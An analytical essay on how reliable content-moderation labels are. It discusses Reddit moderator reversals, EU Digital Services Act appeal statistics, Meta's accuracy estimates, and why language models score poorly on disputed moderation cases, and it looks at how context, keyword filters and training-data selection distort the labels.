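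If senior moderators prevail because of their rank, the last action on a comment partly reflects authority. A program scored against that action would then sometimes lose points for agreeing with a competent junior moderator. A panel of moderators from the same community could test this by judging the comments with the thread visible but the names and earlier decisions hidden. If senior moderators prevail because they are right, the panel should side with them well over half the time, even in cases where the junior moderator had the last word.

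### Reversals without disagreement

Circumstances can change between two decisions. Meta warns in *Restored content* that restoring a post "doesn't necessarily mean a mistake was made". For example, it removed some posts for containing a malicious link, then restored them after learning that the link was no longer harmful. Both decisions were right when Meta made them. Likewise, a Reddit moderator may take down a heated thread for an evening and put it back the next morning.

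A single mistake can also lead to many reversals. If Meta has wrongly removed many copies of the same post, one successful appeal is enough to restore them all. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta could have undone those removals without anyone changing their mind about what the rules allow.

Other reversals happen because the second moderator knows more. For example, only the second may have looked up the history behind "lovely blue front door". Reddit's logs record who acted and when, but not which threads or profiles the moderator opened first, so they can't be used to tell which reversals are real differences of judgment.

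The lack of a reversal doesn't make a label reliable either. With 4.27 million actions on 3.7 million comments, at most about 570,000 comments, or 15%, can have received a second action. Some of the others were also reviewed again, since a moderator who agrees with a colleague's removal doesn't need to act. But volunteers with a queue to clear have little reason to reread each other's decisions.

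If 70 in 100 moderators would remove a certain kind of insult, two moderators picked at random would disagree about it 42% of the time. If a second moderator independently judged only one in ten of these comments, about 4% of the insults would be disputed and 96% undisputed, although all of them are equally contestable. The undisputed group therefore mixes clear cases with close calls that only one person judged. Comparing it with the disputed group will understate how much contestable labels matter.

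The same problem makes the gap between bots and people hard to interpret. Comments that AutoModerator removes go to the queue for a person to check, whereas a human moderator's removals usually get no further review. Moderators probably make fewer mistakes than keyword filters, but their colleagues also have far fewer chances to catch those mistakes.

### Appeals on large platforms

Users of commercial platforms can appeal moderation decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer an internal appeal. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding.

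Several sources now give reversal rates under this law. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals for the whole period. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, reports on its own cases from April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, give figures for another outside body, User Rights, where Eder and Russo work.

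| Source | Decisions that got a second look | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 165 million appealed to the platforms themselves | 30% |
| Maynard | 45.3 million appealed to the platforms, July to December 2025 | 39.1% |
| European Commission | Cases closed by outside bodies, January to June 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Nearly 600 removals | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | More than 2,100 decisions to leave content up | 63% |
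| Eder and colleagues | User Rights cases with a review of the substance | 72.1% |

Maynard calls the internal reversal rate the nearest thing in these reports to a "self-graded error rate". But the rate is a poor guide to how often platforms err, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Similarly, Meta says in *Appealed content* that the number of appeals does not measure accuracy, because people appeal for many reasons.

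Meta also estimates what share of all its removals are correct, whether or not anybody appealed. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it estimated that about one removal in ten was a mistake. The contrast is starker at TikTok, which by Maynard's count reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about, while Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions.

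TikTok's two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, but they could easily both be true. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, and suppose that users appeal wrong decisions *k* times as often as right ones. If the platform reverses every wrong decision that it reviews and no others, the reversal rate is

R = *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

Suppose 24,000 of a million removals are wrong. If 12,000 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 14,000 of the other 976,000, the platform will reverse 46% of the appealed decisions. In this example, users whose posts were wrongly removed are about 35 times as likely to appeal as the others (*k* ≈ 35). That is plausible, since most people who post spam know it is spam and have little reason to appeal.

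The formula also shows why comparing platforms' reversal rates is risky. YouTube reversed only 9.6% of appealed decisions. If its error rate were also 2.4%, *k* would be just over 4, so YouTube may receive more hopeless appeals. Some evidence supports this. In the same half-year, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of the total for all the platforms in Maynard's data. But a platform that is reluctant to admit mistakes would also have a low reversal rate.

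Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites a test by HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. HateAid succeeded in 24% of its internal complaints about platforms' negative decisions in 2024, but only 7.2% in 2025. The platforms may have become less willing to reconsider, or they may have made better first decisions, leaving fewer mistakes to correct.

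Whether a decision is reversed also depends on what the second reviewer sees. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain their objections or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the second reviewer sees only the post that the first one saw, they will repeat many errors caused by missing context, and those decisions will be recorded as upheld.

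### Outside bodies and the Oversight Board

The outside bodies reverse more decisions, but many of their rulings don't depend on the content. Appeals Centre Europe can decide in the user's favor by default if a platform fails to send the disputed material. It did so 7,378 times, mostly over suspended accounts, and reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases. Platforms lost 88% of all these cases, but only 59% of those in which the content was reviewed.

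Eder and colleagues report something similar at User Rights, where 66% of decisions about restricted content were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. Maynard finds that platforms lost 85.5% of outside disputes in late 2025, and asks whether only the strongest cases reach that stage or whether platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Default decisions probably explain much of that loss rate.

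The cases these bodies review are far from a random sample. Three organizations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed over content platforms had left up. They won 68% of these disputes, and the Slovak group digiQ won 84%. Such groups collect examples to show that platforms neglect a problem, and they presumably pick clear ones. Another organization submitted racist comments posted around a Champions League football match, and the Centre sided with the organization in all 20 cases it had reviewed.

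Rates also vary by subject. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech, but only 37% for harassment and 31% for misinformation. People who report harassment may be less selective than the campaign groups, so the lower rate doesn't show that platforms handle harassment better.

Still, the Centre's reviews are closer to a real second opinion than most reversals on Reddit, because its staff apply the platform's own rules to the same content. The platforms have carried out only a handful of the Centre's decisions for the three groups, and have rejected or ignored the rest. Treating the last action as correct, as Alipour and colleagues do for Reddit, would count the platforms as right in nearly all of these cases, because they control what stays online.

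Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review some of its moderation decisions, is more selective still. It chooses a few difficult cases that are likely to affect many users, so even a very high reversal rate would be little evidence of how often moderators get ordinary cases wrong. The Board's rulings are more useful for working out what a rule means in a hard case. Meta describes the Board's influence mainly in terms of its recommendations. By the end of 2025, the company had responded to 326 of them and committed to carrying out 80%, or at least to exploring whether it could.

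### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Checking decisions whether or not somebody objected to them avoids the selection problem. Meta's accuracy estimate is a step in this direction. The company's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The estimate covers only removals, so it doesn't measure how often Meta wrongly leaves something up.

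Whether a removal counts as an error also depends on who checks it. Meta reported in 2025 that its measured rates of nudity, graphic violence and, on Facebook, bullying had risen largely because it had changed how it trains reviewers, which affected how they labeled the samples. If training can change those labels, it can probably also change whether reviewers judge a removal to be correct. Some of the 9% of Facebook removals that count as errors may be close calls on which the first reviewer's decision was as defensible as the second's. To estimate how many, Meta could have two reviewers judge each sampled post without knowing the original decision, and publish how often they disagree.

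## Are reversed decisions harder to predict from the text?

Compared with human decisions that nobody disputed, final decisions are harder to predict from the comment's text when human moderators reverse each other, but slightly easier when a person reverses a bot. Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently difficult and that better language models may not be enough. Their measurements support a narrower claim, and their sampling method may explain part of the gap between the groups.

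### The four groups compared

The researchers sampled 24,000 cases, taking from each community 250 disputed cases that ended in approval, 250 that ended in removal, and the same numbers of undisputed cases. They divided the cases by whether a bot had taken part, and dropped the few disputes in which a bot acted last, which seemed to come from faulty bot settings. In almost all the remaining disputes involving a bot, a person reversed the bot's decision.

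They compared the groups' PVI scores, which measure how much the text helped RoBERTa-large predict the recorded label, at matching percentiles. For each group, they found the score below which the lowest 5% of comments fall, then the lowest 10%, and so on, and subtracted the corresponding score for undisputed human decisions. A negative difference at the 10% point, for example, means that the group's hard comments are harder to predict than those among undisputed human decisions.

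Disputes among human moderators and undisputed bot decisions both scored lower than undisputed human decisions at nearly every point in the distribution. For both groups, the gap was widest among the hardest comments, narrowed around the median and widened again towards the top. Bot decisions that a person had reversed scored higher than undisputed human decisions throughout, and the difference was largest among the hardest comments.

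A disputed case can therefore be easy to predict. In one such case, a person reversed a bot's decision and approved a comment giving friendly advice on taking up chess later in life. Most readers would expect that approval. The outcome can also be hard to predict when nobody disputes it, for example when a bot removes a harmless comment because the account is new and nobody checks the removal.

Disputes involving bots scored as easier, and they make up at least 92% of the disputed cases in the log. So when Alipour and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that gray area cases are "inherently harder to adjudicate than undisputed cases", their claim holds at most for disputes among people.

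Even there, the text of many comments apparently misled RoBERTa, rather than simply being too vague. Disputes among people had lower PVI scores than undisputed human decisions at almost every percentile, with the largest gap at the bottom. Uninformative comments get a PVI near zero, so if vagueness were the explanation, the disputes would have scored higher than undisputed decisions at the low percentiles and lower only at the high ones.

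### Six language models on the same cases

The six language models, which had the community's rules in the prompt, show a similar split. This table gives each model's macro-F1 against the last action in the log.

| Model | Undisputed, human | Bot reversed by a person | Dispute among people | Undisputed, bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
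| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

None of these scores is far above the 0.5 that guessing would give, but every model scored at least 0.56 on undisputed human decisions and on reversed bot decisions, and none scored above 0.52 on the other two groups. This consistency across models is the best evidence for the researchers' view, because it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of RoBERTa.

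Larger models did about as well as smaller ones on undisputed human decisions but clearly better on disputes among people, where Llama 70B had a macro-F1 of 0.51 and Llama 8B had 0.39. More capable models may handle such disputes better, or they may spread their answers more evenly. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0.33 on balanced data, so Llama 8B may have scored 0.39 by giving the same answer almost every time.

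Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried eleven prompts on the four open models. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across prompts was about 0.07 for Qwen 7B and 0.03 for Qwen 32B, roughly half the gap between each model's easiest and hardest groups. Prompt wording probably doesn't explain why all six models did poorly on the same groups, but small differences between models mean little.

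### How the mix of labels could lower the scores

The sample has equal numbers of approvals and removals overall, but not necessarily within each of the four groups, and Alipour and colleagues don't report the split. The log allows a rough estimate for the disputed cases. When a bot acts first, disputes mostly end in approval. When a person acts first, the initial decision is more often an approval, so more of these disputes should end in removal.

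The researchers sampled equal numbers of approved and removed disputes, so nearly all of the approved disputes probably involved a bot, compared with only about half of the removed ones. If every community resembled the combined log, more than nine in ten of the sampled disputes among people would have ended in removal, compared with about a third of the reversed bot decisions. The real imbalance is probably smaller because communities differ in how much they use bots.

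An uneven mix of labels lowers macro-F1 even if a program is just as good at recognizing each label. A program that gets 60% of removals and 60% of approvals right has a macro-F1 of 0.60 on a group with equal numbers of both. If moderators instead removed 850 of 1,000 comments, the program would correctly remove 510 and wrongly remove 60, for an F1 of 0.72 on "remove". It would correctly approve only 90 comments and wrongly approve 340, for an F1 of 0.31 on "approve". The average is 0.51, the same as Llama 70B's score for disputes among people. On a group with 65% approvals, the same program would score 0.59, the same as Llama 70B's score for reversed bot decisions.

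The match is this close partly by luck, since the true splits are unknown. But the calculation shows that the whole gap in macro-F1 could arise even if no group were harder to judge. Undisputed bot decisions may also be mostly removals, given that 95% of the bots' first actions in disputes were removals.

An uneven mix of labels also weakens the argument from the six models' agreement, because it would affect all of them. PVI is less vulnerable, since its formula doesn't depend on how common each label is within a group. Still, if approved comments are easier for RoBERTa to recognize than removed ones, any group of mostly removals will score lower. The researchers could check this by publishing the share of removals and the share of approvals that each model got right in each group.

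### When does Llama 70B match a moderator?

The researchers then examined what predicts whether Llama 70B, their best model, gives the same answer as a particular moderator. They used 13,271 cases in which a human moderator had acted on a disputed comment, and fitted a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates the effect of each feature while also giving each community its own starting point. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a match divided by the probability of a mismatch, so zero corresponds to a match rate of 50%. Their estimates are

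log-odds of a match = 0.11 + 0.50 × PVI + 0.12 × experience − 0.16 × approval + topic + community

Experience is the time since the moderator joined the team, and approval is 1 if the moderator approved the comment and 0 if they removed it. The researchers centered PVI and experience on their averages and divided them by two standard deviations. A PVI coefficient of 0.50 is therefore the effect of raising PVI from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

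For a removal by a moderator of average experience, this change in PVI raises the log-odds of a match from −0.14 to 0.36, and the match rate from about 47% to 59%. The communities' starting points have a standard deviation of 0.28, and moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above it raises the log-odds from −0.17 to 0.39, and the match rate from about 46% to 60%. The moderator's experience and the type of decision have much smaller effects. The same change in experience raises the match rate from 51% to 54%, and Llama matches 53% of removals and 49% of approvals.

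Llama also matched moderators more often on comments about a community's own subject (coefficient 0.30) and about general subjects such as politics (0.23). The researchers suggest that the description and rules in the prompt help with these topics. For borderline content, such as low-effort posts and personal attacks, the coefficient was 0.05 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11). They take this as confirmation that trolling remains a blind spot for language models, but a small and uncertain positive effect is weak evidence that models do especially badly on such content.

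The PVI and community effects are about equally large, so Alipour and colleagues infer that local norms matter as much as the cases' inherent complexity. But neither effect isolates the factor they attribute it to. A community's starting point also reflects how it sets up its bots, how clearly it writes its rules, and how often its disputes end in removal.

PVI is a doubtful measure of complexity here because when a person reverses a bot, that person's action is usually both the label used to compute PVI and the action used to score Llama. The coefficient therefore largely measures whether RoBERTa and Llama succeed on the same comments. If a moderator restored a comment for a reason that wasn't in either model's input, the comment would get a low PVI and Llama would predict the wrong action, even if the wording was clear.

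When two moderators disagree and each acted only once, Llama's answer always matches one of the two decisions, so its match rate is 50% regardless of PVI. The effect of PVI must therefore come mostly from reversed bot decisions, and perhaps partly from longer disputes. It is not evidence that unclear text causes Llama's errors where people disagree.

The same arithmetic may explain why Llama matched more removals than approvals. When two people disagree about a comment, Llama matches the one who removed it whenever it answers "remove". If it gives that answer slightly more than half the time, it will match removals at a higher rate than approvals, even if it is no better at recognizing removals.

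### Is the difficulty inherent?

The published abstract adds a judgment, absent from earlier versions, that "focusing on improving these models is unpromising." Alipour and colleagues may be right that when people disagree about a decision, a better model won't match the log much more often. But that wouldn't show that the difficulty is inherent in the comment.

When human moderators disagree about a comment, its PVI depends on who acted last. If RoBERTa gives "approve" a probability of 0.8, the score is +0.68 when the dispute ends in approval, but −1.32 if one more moderator then removes the comment. A negative score here means that the model's prediction matched the overruled moderator's decision, so it doesn't always mean that the model misread the comment.

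Neither RoBERTa nor the six language models were given the thread, so their results can't show how much better a model with more context would do. If competent moderators would disagree about such comments, it would make sense to follow the researchers' advice and send the comments to several moderators or to more experienced ones. But in that case, the contestable labels rather than the text would limit the models' accuracy.

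*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) shows how much the choice of label matters. It found that a model at Reddit had an F1 of only 45.7% against recorded decisions, although a second model judged 92.3% of the first model's decisions defensible under the rules.

### Newer models and added context

Alipour and colleagues published their code but withheld their data for ethical reasons, so anyone testing a newer model on the same comments would have to collect the logs again. The models they used are already dated. The Llama and Qwen models came out in 2024 and 2025, and the version of GPT-5 Mini is from August 2025. Tests with newer models and other data help show whether the low scores come from the models, the information they were given, or the decisions they had to match.

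The most discouraging results come from *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 13,371 Reddit comments for which a human moderator had publicly named the broken rule. *PluRule* pairs each one with a comment from the same post that drew no response from a moderator. A model has to pick the broken rule from the community's list or answer that no rule was broken. Always answering that no rule was broken would be right half the time. Given only the comment and the rules, GPT-5.2 was right in 55.0% of cases. Adding the thread, the original post and labels showing who was speaking raised this to only 57.7%.

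However, the task is harder than choosing between approval and removal. In one example, a user in a community about Santa Monica accused another of working for the billionaire Dell, whom the commenter called a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. The answer counted as an error even though the model correctly identified the comment as breaking a rule. The added context also left out users' histories, which some decisions depend on.

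Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, got a much larger improvement on the same data by adding earlier decisions. They used Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of writing text. They gave it the rules, the five most similar comments from the same community, and the moderators' decisions on those comments. In six large communities, its accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. Jev named the right rule for 62.3% of violations, up from 37.1%, while its accuracy on comments that broke no rule hardly changed.

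The gain was smaller on the full test set, from 48.4% to 53.6%. This is understandable, since only 861 of the 1,989 communities in the test have any earlier decisions in the training data. A second model, Laya, did slightly worse in the six large communities when given the examples, so they don't help every model. But Jev's improvement shows that many comments were hard to classify only because the model lacked information about how the community applied its rules. A larger model wouldn't necessarily have that information either, but a few old decisions can supply it. This explanation also fits the large differences between communities in Llama's match rate.

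Training on a community's decisions can also supply this knowledge. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to moderate particular communities, using 150,000 comments from 15 subreddits. These models were on average 11.5% more accurate than much larger models that received only instructions. *The Gray Area*'s benchmark also used only instructions, so its scores aren't an upper limit even for models of that generation. An older study, *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), reports that giving models the community and the conversation history improved detection of rule violations by nearly 50% over models without context.

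GPT-5.2's small benefit from the thread may therefore be a poor measure of how much useful information the thread contains. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think so, although it studied which comments a community upvotes, not which ones it removes. It scored models by the probability that they rank a popular comment above an unpopular one, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding the comment being replied to raised the score of GPT-4o, working from instructions, only from 0.61 to 0.62. It raised the score of Gemma, a much smaller model trained on the task, from 0.66 to 0.71. The parent comment contained useful information, but GPT-4o made little use of it without training.

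More consistent labels may also help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers independently judged every post's text and images under the platform's policy, agreeing with a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled the disagreements. One set consisted of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not flagged but that closely resembled posts it had flagged. The researchers judged about 35% of them unsafe. In identifying the unsafe posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.83 and GPT-5.6 had 0.79, while flagging every post would give 0.51.

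Resemblance to forbidden content evidently doesn't make a post hard for current models to classify when its labelers mostly agree and the model is given what they saw. But the comparison with Reddit is loose, because many of Bluesky's categories concern sexual or graphic images, which may be easier to recognize than trolling, and because a single policy covers the whole platform. The F1 here is also for unsafe posts only, so it isn't comparable with the macro-F1 scores from Reddit.

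None of these tests looks separately at comments that human moderators disagreed about. They show that earlier decisions and training can make moderation on Reddit more predictable, but that may not hold for these comments, which are the most plausible cases of inherent difficulty. A new test on the logs could give a current model the thread and similar past decisions, then report its accuracy on each label for all four groups. If the model improved as much on the comments moderators disagreed about as on the other groups, many of those comments were not inherently hard to predict.

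## Which errors come from crude filters, missing context or the wrong training data?

Many moderation errors involve comments that are easy to understand and that competent moderators would judge alike. Some of these errors come from keyword filters that match a few letters, and others from models trained on the wrong examples. Reddit's logs also contain removals unrelated to what the comment said. Some comments can't be judged without the rest of the conversation, but people may well agree about them after reading the thread, so these decisions aren't necessarily contestable.

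### Filters that react to a few letters

Alipour and colleagues give examples from their logs of comments removed by AutoModerator, Reddit's keyword bot. One user wrote "fellow europoor here" and joked about keeping some body fat until spring. "Europoor" is a teasing word for a European, and the community's racism filter included it. Another comment described some people as "too entrenched in education". According to the log, AutoModerator removed it under a ban on transgender topics after matching the letters "tren" in "entrenched".

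Anyone who reads these comments can see at once that the filter made a mistake. A program that can recognize when people are joking about themselves would probably have prevented the first error, and matching whole words would have prevented the second.

If nobody restores such a comment, "remove" becomes the recorded label. In political communities, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot" and "insane", and moderators rarely reversed these removals. One removed comment was by a user who was "scrolling comments like an idiot". A language model that approves this comment is counted as wrong. Some of these communities may want the word removed in any context, but others probably don't check the bot's removals. This could be one reason language models matched undisputed bot decisions so poorly.

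Simple filters work well for some purposes. Moderators seldom disputed removals for spam, perhaps because links to known spam sites and typical formatting are easy to match.

Large language models can also give too much weight to a single word. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared models' labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

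Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this. On comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, Haiku's rate still rose from 8% to 43%. When the researchers changed "you" to the third person in clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Part of that fall may be reasonable, since the change can turn a personal attack into a remark about someone else. Many moderators would also flag one of the comments that no rater called toxic, "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", but flagging the article recommendation was clearly a mistake.

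### Removals that have little to do with the words

Alipour and colleagues found that almost 40% of the comments entered the log because moderators were reviewing the whole thread. A moderator who takes down a thread that has turned into a fight may also take down a harmless comment about the weather. That comment gets the label "remove", although nobody decided that it broke a rule. Other comments disappear because the author's account is too new or has too little karma, a score based on other users' votes. Anyone who knows the account's age and karma can predict these removals perfectly, and the words of the comment don't help.

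These comments score poorly on any measure of how well the text predicts the label, even if their meaning is plain. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a balanced sample depend only on the thread or the account, and that a program judges the other 60% with 80% accuracy. It can only guess at the first 40%, so its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If it judged the other 60% perfectly, its overall accuracy would still be only 80%.

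Most of the comments from whole-thread reviews must be in the undisputed groups. At most 7.8% of the comments in the log were disputed, so even if all of those came from whole-thread reviews, about a third of the undisputed comments did too. Alipour and colleagues tried to exclude removals based on account status, but warn that their method may have missed some. If thread reviews also remained in the sample used to test language models, they lowered the models' scores especially on undisputed decisions, and may have hidden part of the gap between those scores and the scores on decisions that people disputed.

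### What changes when annotators see the conversation

Several research teams have measured the effect of context by collecting labels for the same comments with and without the surrounding conversation. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the comment it replied to. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the earlier messages in the thread visible. About three months later, the same pool of workers labeled the tweets without those messages.

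For *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), annotators labeled 10,000 news comments with the parent comment visible. Yue and Vance compared most of these labels with the original labels, which came from raters who had not seen the parent comment.

| Comments | Toxic or abusive, text alone | Toxic or abusive, with context | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
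| 250 from Wikipedia (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| 8,018 tweets (Menini and colleagues) | 18% | 10% | At least 8% |
| 9,903 replies on news sites (Yue and Vance) | 7.2% | 1.2% | At least 6% |

The last two rows give minimums because they come from totals, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Among the tweets, a change of a few percent meant that nearly half of the "abusive" labels disappeared.

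Context can make a comment look better or worse. "Great argument!" on Wikipedia sounds like praise, but it answered a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid". On Twitter, "I'm fucking hanging up now" sounds hostile, but the writer was playing along with a friend's joke about a phone call. Menini and colleagues found that the correlation between the presence of a swear word and the label "abusive" was 0.77 when annotators saw tweets in isolation and 0.39 when they had read the thread (1 would be a perfect match). Testing on isolated tweets would therefore make a filter that looks for swear words seem much better than it is.

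Context may not explain all of these changes, since two groups of people who saw exactly the same comments would also differ on some of them. The tweets came from an older dataset in which 1,931 of them had the label "abusive" or "hateful". When Menini and colleagues had the tweets labeled again without context, under new instructions, the number fell to 1,472, so new annotators and instructions alone changed at least 6% of the labels. The further fall to 800 is better evidence for an effect of context, since the workers came from the same pool and the method was otherwise the same. For the news comments, both the raters and the context differed.

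The increase on Wikipedia may also be due to chance. Nine labels changed to toxic and four to non-toxic, and 13 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about a quarter of the time. In a larger set of 20,000 comments, annotators who saw the context labeled 1.5% toxic, compared with 0.6% for annotators who didn't see it. This suggests that the increase is real, although the two groups labeled different comments.

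### When the conversation settles the case

If annotators disagree about "I'm fucking hanging up now" but all call it a joke after reading the thread, they disagreed because the text alone didn't show what the writer was doing. The label isn't contestable, since they came to agree without changing their standards for what to allow.

Missing context can also make people agree on the wrong label. If they had all called the tweet abusive at first, the label would have looked settled, and a program that correctly classified it as a joke would have counted as wrong. Agreement among people who saw only the text is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

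Context can change the majority label without settling the case. If six in ten annotators call a comment toxic without the thread and four in ten do with it, the label changes, but the annotators are as divided as before. Researchers therefore need to compare agreement with and without context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report this for 123 texts, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. If missing context had caused most of the disagreement, agreement should have risen.

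That is some evidence that these annotators really differed in judgment, but the sample was small, and they saw only the parent comment and the title. Context seems to matter more in longer threads. It reduced the number of "abusive" labels by 42% among the tweets with one earlier message and by 56% among those with six or more. None of these experiments showed annotators the author's history.

### Can models use the context?

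Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the parent comment as context, but none significantly improved performance. Only about 5% of the labels were sensitive to context, so there was little room for improvement.

The best classifier that Menini and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of 0.89 when neither it nor the annotators saw the thread, but at most 0.77 when both did. The labels also changed between the two tests, so the lower score doesn't show that the thread made the classifier worse. Labels for isolated tweets follow swear words closely, which is an easy pattern to learn. To measure what the thread contributes, one would also need to test a classifier that sees only the tweet, using labels from people who read the thread.

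How a program receives the context also affects its performance. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews experiments in which simply attaching the earlier posts to the comment lowered performance. Processing the context separately and then combining it with the comment generally worked better.

Current language models can read a whole thread, but they don't always interpret it as people do. Among replies on news sites, annotators who saw the parent comment found slightly less toxicity deeper in the thread, a fall of 0.13 percentage points per level. When Haiku 5.5 labeled replies with the same parent comments, toxicity rose by 1.92 points per level. Yue and Vance found that the model's bias against deeper replies was larger with the parent comment than without it. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of 2,166 cases that combine images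 and text, models often failed both to judge whether they had enough evidence for a decision and to update the decision once they received the missing context.

Models seem to benefit more reliably from information about the community. Users may post medical advice on r/askdocs but not on r/bodyweightfitness, as Ye, Sikka and colleagues note in *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023). *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that, across 97 subreddits, models with information about the subreddit consistently did better than versions without it.

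Past decisions can show how people apply a rule. They improved the model Jev's results on Reddit comments, and Mazzoni and Failla found a larger effect with Facebook's hate speech policy. In their test, Jev had to choose among 41 kinds of violation or no violation. It chose the recorded answer for 29.4% of sentences when given only the written policy, and for 51.6% when it also saw the five most similar sentences with their labels. Jev may partly have learned the annotators' habits rather than the meaning of the policy, and scoring it against their labels can't distinguish between the two.

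### Learning from the wrong comments

Developers can also train a program for the wrong task. Ye and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits and later checked which ones moderators had removed. They then tested models that other researchers had trained to detect offensive tweets. One model had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on tweets and 0.79 at recognizing offensive comments on Reddit, but only 0.48 at predicting removals. About 72% of the removed comments that the researchers checked by hand weren't offensive. One of these told users to contact somebody on Instagram, and probably broke a rule against self-promotion.

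Training a model on actual removals helped, but it still failed to predict many of them. In a balanced sample of 2,000 comments, both this model and the offensiveness classifiers passed about 48% of the comments that moderators had removed. One of these was just "was this written by a cat". Some presumably broke a rule of their particular community, which the model had no information about, and others may have been removed along with their threads.

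Ye and colleagues count comments as kept even if no moderator ever looked at them. This practice is common because approvals are rarely public. Samory tested how well a program trained on such data judges the comments that moderators actually review.

The study covers 49 subreddits that publish their logs. It leaves out comments shorter than 50 characters and comments on which moderators took opposite actions. For each subreddit, Samory trained two simple classifiers that add up a weight for each word in a comment and ignore word order. One learned from removed and never-reviewed comments, and the other from removed and approved comments, with equal numbers of each label. The table gives their median accuracy.

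| Training data | Removed vs. never reviewed | Removed vs. approved |
|---|---|---|
| Removed and never-reviewed comments | 74% | 58% |
| Removed and approved comments | 60% | 66% |

A classifier trained on the usual kind of data scored well on its own task but did little better than guessing on moderators' real decisions. It recognized only 46% of approved comments, so it would have removed the other 54%. Given its 58% accuracy, it must have caught about 70% of the removed comments. If it caught the same share of removed comments in the first test, it flagged only about 22% of the comments there that nobody had reviewed. These figures are rough because they come from medians, but they show that the classifier treated approved comments more like removed ones than like ordinary ones.

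### Why reviewed comments look alike

Since moderators mostly approve comments that a user or a filter has flagged, approved comments usually have something suspicious about them. Samory found that approved comments contained more anger, more swearing and more uses of "you" than never-reviewed comments, and in these respects were closer to removed ones. Many were about divisive subjects or criticized the moderators. But when Samory used a neural network to compare what comments were about, approved comments weren't consistently closer to removed ones.

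A classifier trained on removed and never-reviewed comments can't separate the chance that moderators review a comment from the chance that they then remove it. Among comments with a certain wording, let *r* be the share that moderators review and *d* the share of reviewed comments that they remove. The ratio of removed to never-reviewed comments is then

*rd* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose moderators review 20% of comments that contain a swear word and 1% of those that don't, and remove half of the reviewed comments in both groups. The ratio of removed to unreviewed comments is then 0.125 for comments with a swear word and about 0.005 for the others. A classifier trained to separate removed from unreviewed comments learns that swearing multiplies the odds of removal by about 25. Training on equal numbers of each doesn't help, because it scales both ratios by the same amount. In the moderation queue,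 where every comment is under review, comments with and without a swear word are equally likely to be removed.

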